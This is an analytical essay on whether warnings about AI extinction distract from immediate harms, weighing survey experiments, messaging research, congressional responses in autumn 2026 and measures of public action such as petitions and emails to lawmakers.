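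Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines and opening passages about catastrophic risks from AI. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the style would be the same across topics.

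Participants then rated the risks and benefits of AI. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

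The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, where a negative number would indicate distraction.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Clear after correcting for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
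| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and after they corrected for testing so many, the drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement instead of a random one, showed no drop. But it included nobody from Britain, so a small effect there remains possible.

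People in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd, since it's hard to think of a bigger impact than human extinction. The question may have been too vague.

Ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because people can give every risk nine out of ten. Asking them to divide $100 between preventing extinction and preventing biased hiring would force a choice. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

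### Journalists, legislators and funders

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and points out that the experiments can't settle what happens in newsrooms and legislatures, because an editor or a senator has to choose what to leave out. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

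The evidence on journalists is the thinnest. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines which found that alarming coverage of AI often draws on existential themes, but this doesn't show that editors dropped stories about bias to make room. Showing that would require counting both kinds of story before and after a famous warning, and nobody seems to have done this for the autumn of 2026.

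The early evidence on legislators and governments was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At the British government's AI Safety Summit days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. The summit is a fair example of what the critics feared, although a government can hold a narrow meeting without neglecting other issues.

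In September 2026 Congress had both kinds of proposal before it. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a law firm's briefing published on the day of Jacob Coxon's resignation post, lists a bill to require an AI "kill switch" and another to require human review when insurers refuse to pay for health care. But members can introduce as many bills as they like, so the time spent on debates and votes is a better measure of priorities.

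Three days after the post, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that the House of Representatives had only four working days left before the November election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a bill about data centres and gave no sign of a broader effort to regulate AI. That week, at least, he made time for a present problem rather than for the risk of extinction.

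Individual politicians can also work on both. Greg Casar, who co-wrote the proposed ban on superintelligence, presented a job-protection plan that summer. He says in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* that voters' main worry about AI is whether it will "devastate my economic future or my kids' economic future".

The effect on research and campaign funding is just as hard to judge. In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the league was $570,000 over five years. The increase is evidence against a sudden loss of support, but foundations plan their grants months ahead, and the league might have received more without the warnings.

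Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, once argued that extinction warnings distract from present harms, but has since said he was wrong. He thinks groups concerned with AI's present harms and groups concerned with catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work, despite being reluctant to cooperate. Some now cooperate. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include an American teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and parents' groups, alongside ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign against superintelligence.

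### The case for talking about jobs and children

Other critics take the danger of extinction seriously but think the warnings don't work. Trippenbach and colleagues argued this in a November 2025 paper from the Seismic Foundation, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. They want rules to reduce catastrophic risk, and they think politicians will adopt these only if voters treat AI as a priority.

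They argued that the warnings had failed by that standard. The 2023 statement on extinction drew extensive coverage, but online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

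Trippenbach and colleagues blame three features of human psychology. One is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of death tend to become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore catch people's attention and then make them dismiss the argument.

People are also bad at imagining exponential growth. If something doubles every year, it is 1,024 times as large after ten years. Someone who expects the first year's increase to repeat each year will predict only 11 times as large. A forecast in which AI systems build better AI systems may feel like science fiction to that person even if the arithmetic is right.

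The remaining barrier is that people engage less with information they can't connect to their own lives. Most parents can more easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend talking about jobs, children and relationships. In their survey, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

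They consider one counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which made many viewers take nuclear war more seriously. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that a warning about extinction can work once people have seen something like the beginning of the disaster.

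To test their advice, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first on average, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method shows which messages people prefer but doesn't measure whether any of them works. If the best message would persuade 12% of readers to write to a politician and the worst would persuade 9%, the worst would still come last despite being nearly as useful. Trippenbach and colleagues present the test as a measure of what would make people act, but participants didn't have to do anything. Their focus groups also give reason to doubt the winning theme, because people in them cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought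 it was up to them to retrain.

Present harms could also distract from extinction risk. A campaign about chatbots and children might lead to a good law on the subject, after which legislators might move on. Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday worries to create "policy demand" for wider measures, but they didn't test whether people who join a campaign over jobs go on to support limits on superintelligence.

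### Did autumn 2026 prove them wrong?

Ten months later, Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone drew far more attention than any earlier warning, and politicians responded within days. This is hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message.

Their defenders could reply that Coxon's warning was unusually concrete, and that the summer's AI break-ins had already given people an example. But no evidence could count against the theory if warnings are classed as concrete or abstract according to whether they succeeded.

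The political response was broad but shallow. Solender counted dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, who called for urgent action. Ideas included a special session and a new committee on AI. In *September spending spree*, Nichols (2026) described a letter, with three names on it that afternoon, urging the Speaker to keep the House in session until it passed AI safeguards. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Trippenbach and colleagues expected a similar reaction from the public.

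Coxon influenced some of the proposals more than others. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a report by news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation largely motivated a bipartisan safety bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. But Bernie Sanders and Casar had announced their proposed ban on superintelligence five days before the post, according to a newsletter by Brett Pollak.

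Trippenbach and colleagues assumed that the public would have to organise before politicians acted. In September, politicians responded to a viral post and the news coverage of it before most people had time to organise, though little of what they did demanded much of them. The paper's narrower claim, that extinction warnings have not produced *sustained* mobilisation, therefore needs to be judged by what the public did.

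### What people did

Seeing a post takes no effort and telling a pollster one is concerned takes very little, but writing to a legislator, giving money or changing one's vote takes more.

The largest count of such action comes from ControlAI, whose website helps people write to their representatives. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain sent over 160,000 messages about extinction from superintelligence between December 2024 and January 2026, about five each. By around June 2026 the total had passed 195,000. These are the group's own figures, but they show that extinction warnings could move some people to act well before Coxon resigned.

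The messages seem to have had a modest effect. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers won over five to ten members of Parliament, or at least 1,000 emails for each supporter. Over 110 British lawmakers had joined the campaign by early 2026, and ControlAI says about half of the lawmakers its staff briefed in person went on to support it. An expert briefing appears to persuade a politician far more often than a constituent's email does.

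After Coxon's post, people also started petitions. The largest in the table below, Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, asks Senate leaders for binding safety laws. The others are on Resistbot, a service that lets people sign letters to Congress by text message. *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* cites Coxon, and *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* supports the Sanders bill. *Push for congressional regulation of AI* combines a superintelligence ban with demands about the land, water and energy that data centres use.

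| Petition or letter | Signatures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Care2, binding safety laws | 29,455 | September to late October |
| Resistbot, AI regulation | 1,577 | 10–29 September |
| Resistbot, ban on superintelligence | 645 | 10–18 September |
| Resistbot, ban plus data-centre rules and other demands | 686 | 30 September–5 October |

The Care2 petition gained about one signature for every 5,700 views of Coxon's opening post. The comparison is rough, because many signers may never have seen the post. It also doesn't show that extinction is a weak subject for a petition, since most people who see any political post do nothing. A fair test would compare the petition with one about jobs or children that received as much publicity.

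The letter with mixed demands gained about 137 signatures a day, while the other two each gained just over 80. The gap is consistent with present harms helping to recruit people, but the numbers are small, and promotion may also explain it because Resistbot users can promote a letter to potential signers.

Street protests have been smaller still. A comment on *One year of PauseAI UK* puts an early 2026 protest at about 300 people and mentions the group's claim that attendance doubles every seven months. Even at that rate, attendance would take nearly seven years to reach a million.

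The best evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues comes from data centres. Lichtenberg cites a Data Center Watch count showing that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Nothing comparable has happened to a superintelligence project. However, people can object to a planned data centre at a council meeting, where somebody has the power to refuse it, but no town council decides whether OpenAI may train its next model. The difference may therefore come from the opportunity to act as much as from the message.

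Election spending is a poor guide to public feeling here, because most of the AI super PACs' known funding came from companies and wealthy investors. Eleven weeks after Coxon's post, grassroots groups were still very underfunded and too few people were acting, according to Gates (2026) in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. Gates founded one such group and was appealing for donations, so this isn't a neutral assessment, but Gates would probably have noticed a large increase in donors.

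No one seems to have reliably measured how many votes the warnings changed in November's elections. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully but the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". If so, a politician could ignore most of these people without losing their votes. Wiblin also thinks opinion is changing quickly and that further AI incidents would make people care more.

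Some campaigners now combine extinction warnings with warnings about present harms. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge promoted by YouTube creators, calls for a global slowdown and lists scams, deepfakes and children's exposure to algorithms alongside human extinction. One creator signed to protect the environment and another to fight misinformation. The creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, though many people will follow several of the channels. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, but the website doesn't show how many people have signed.
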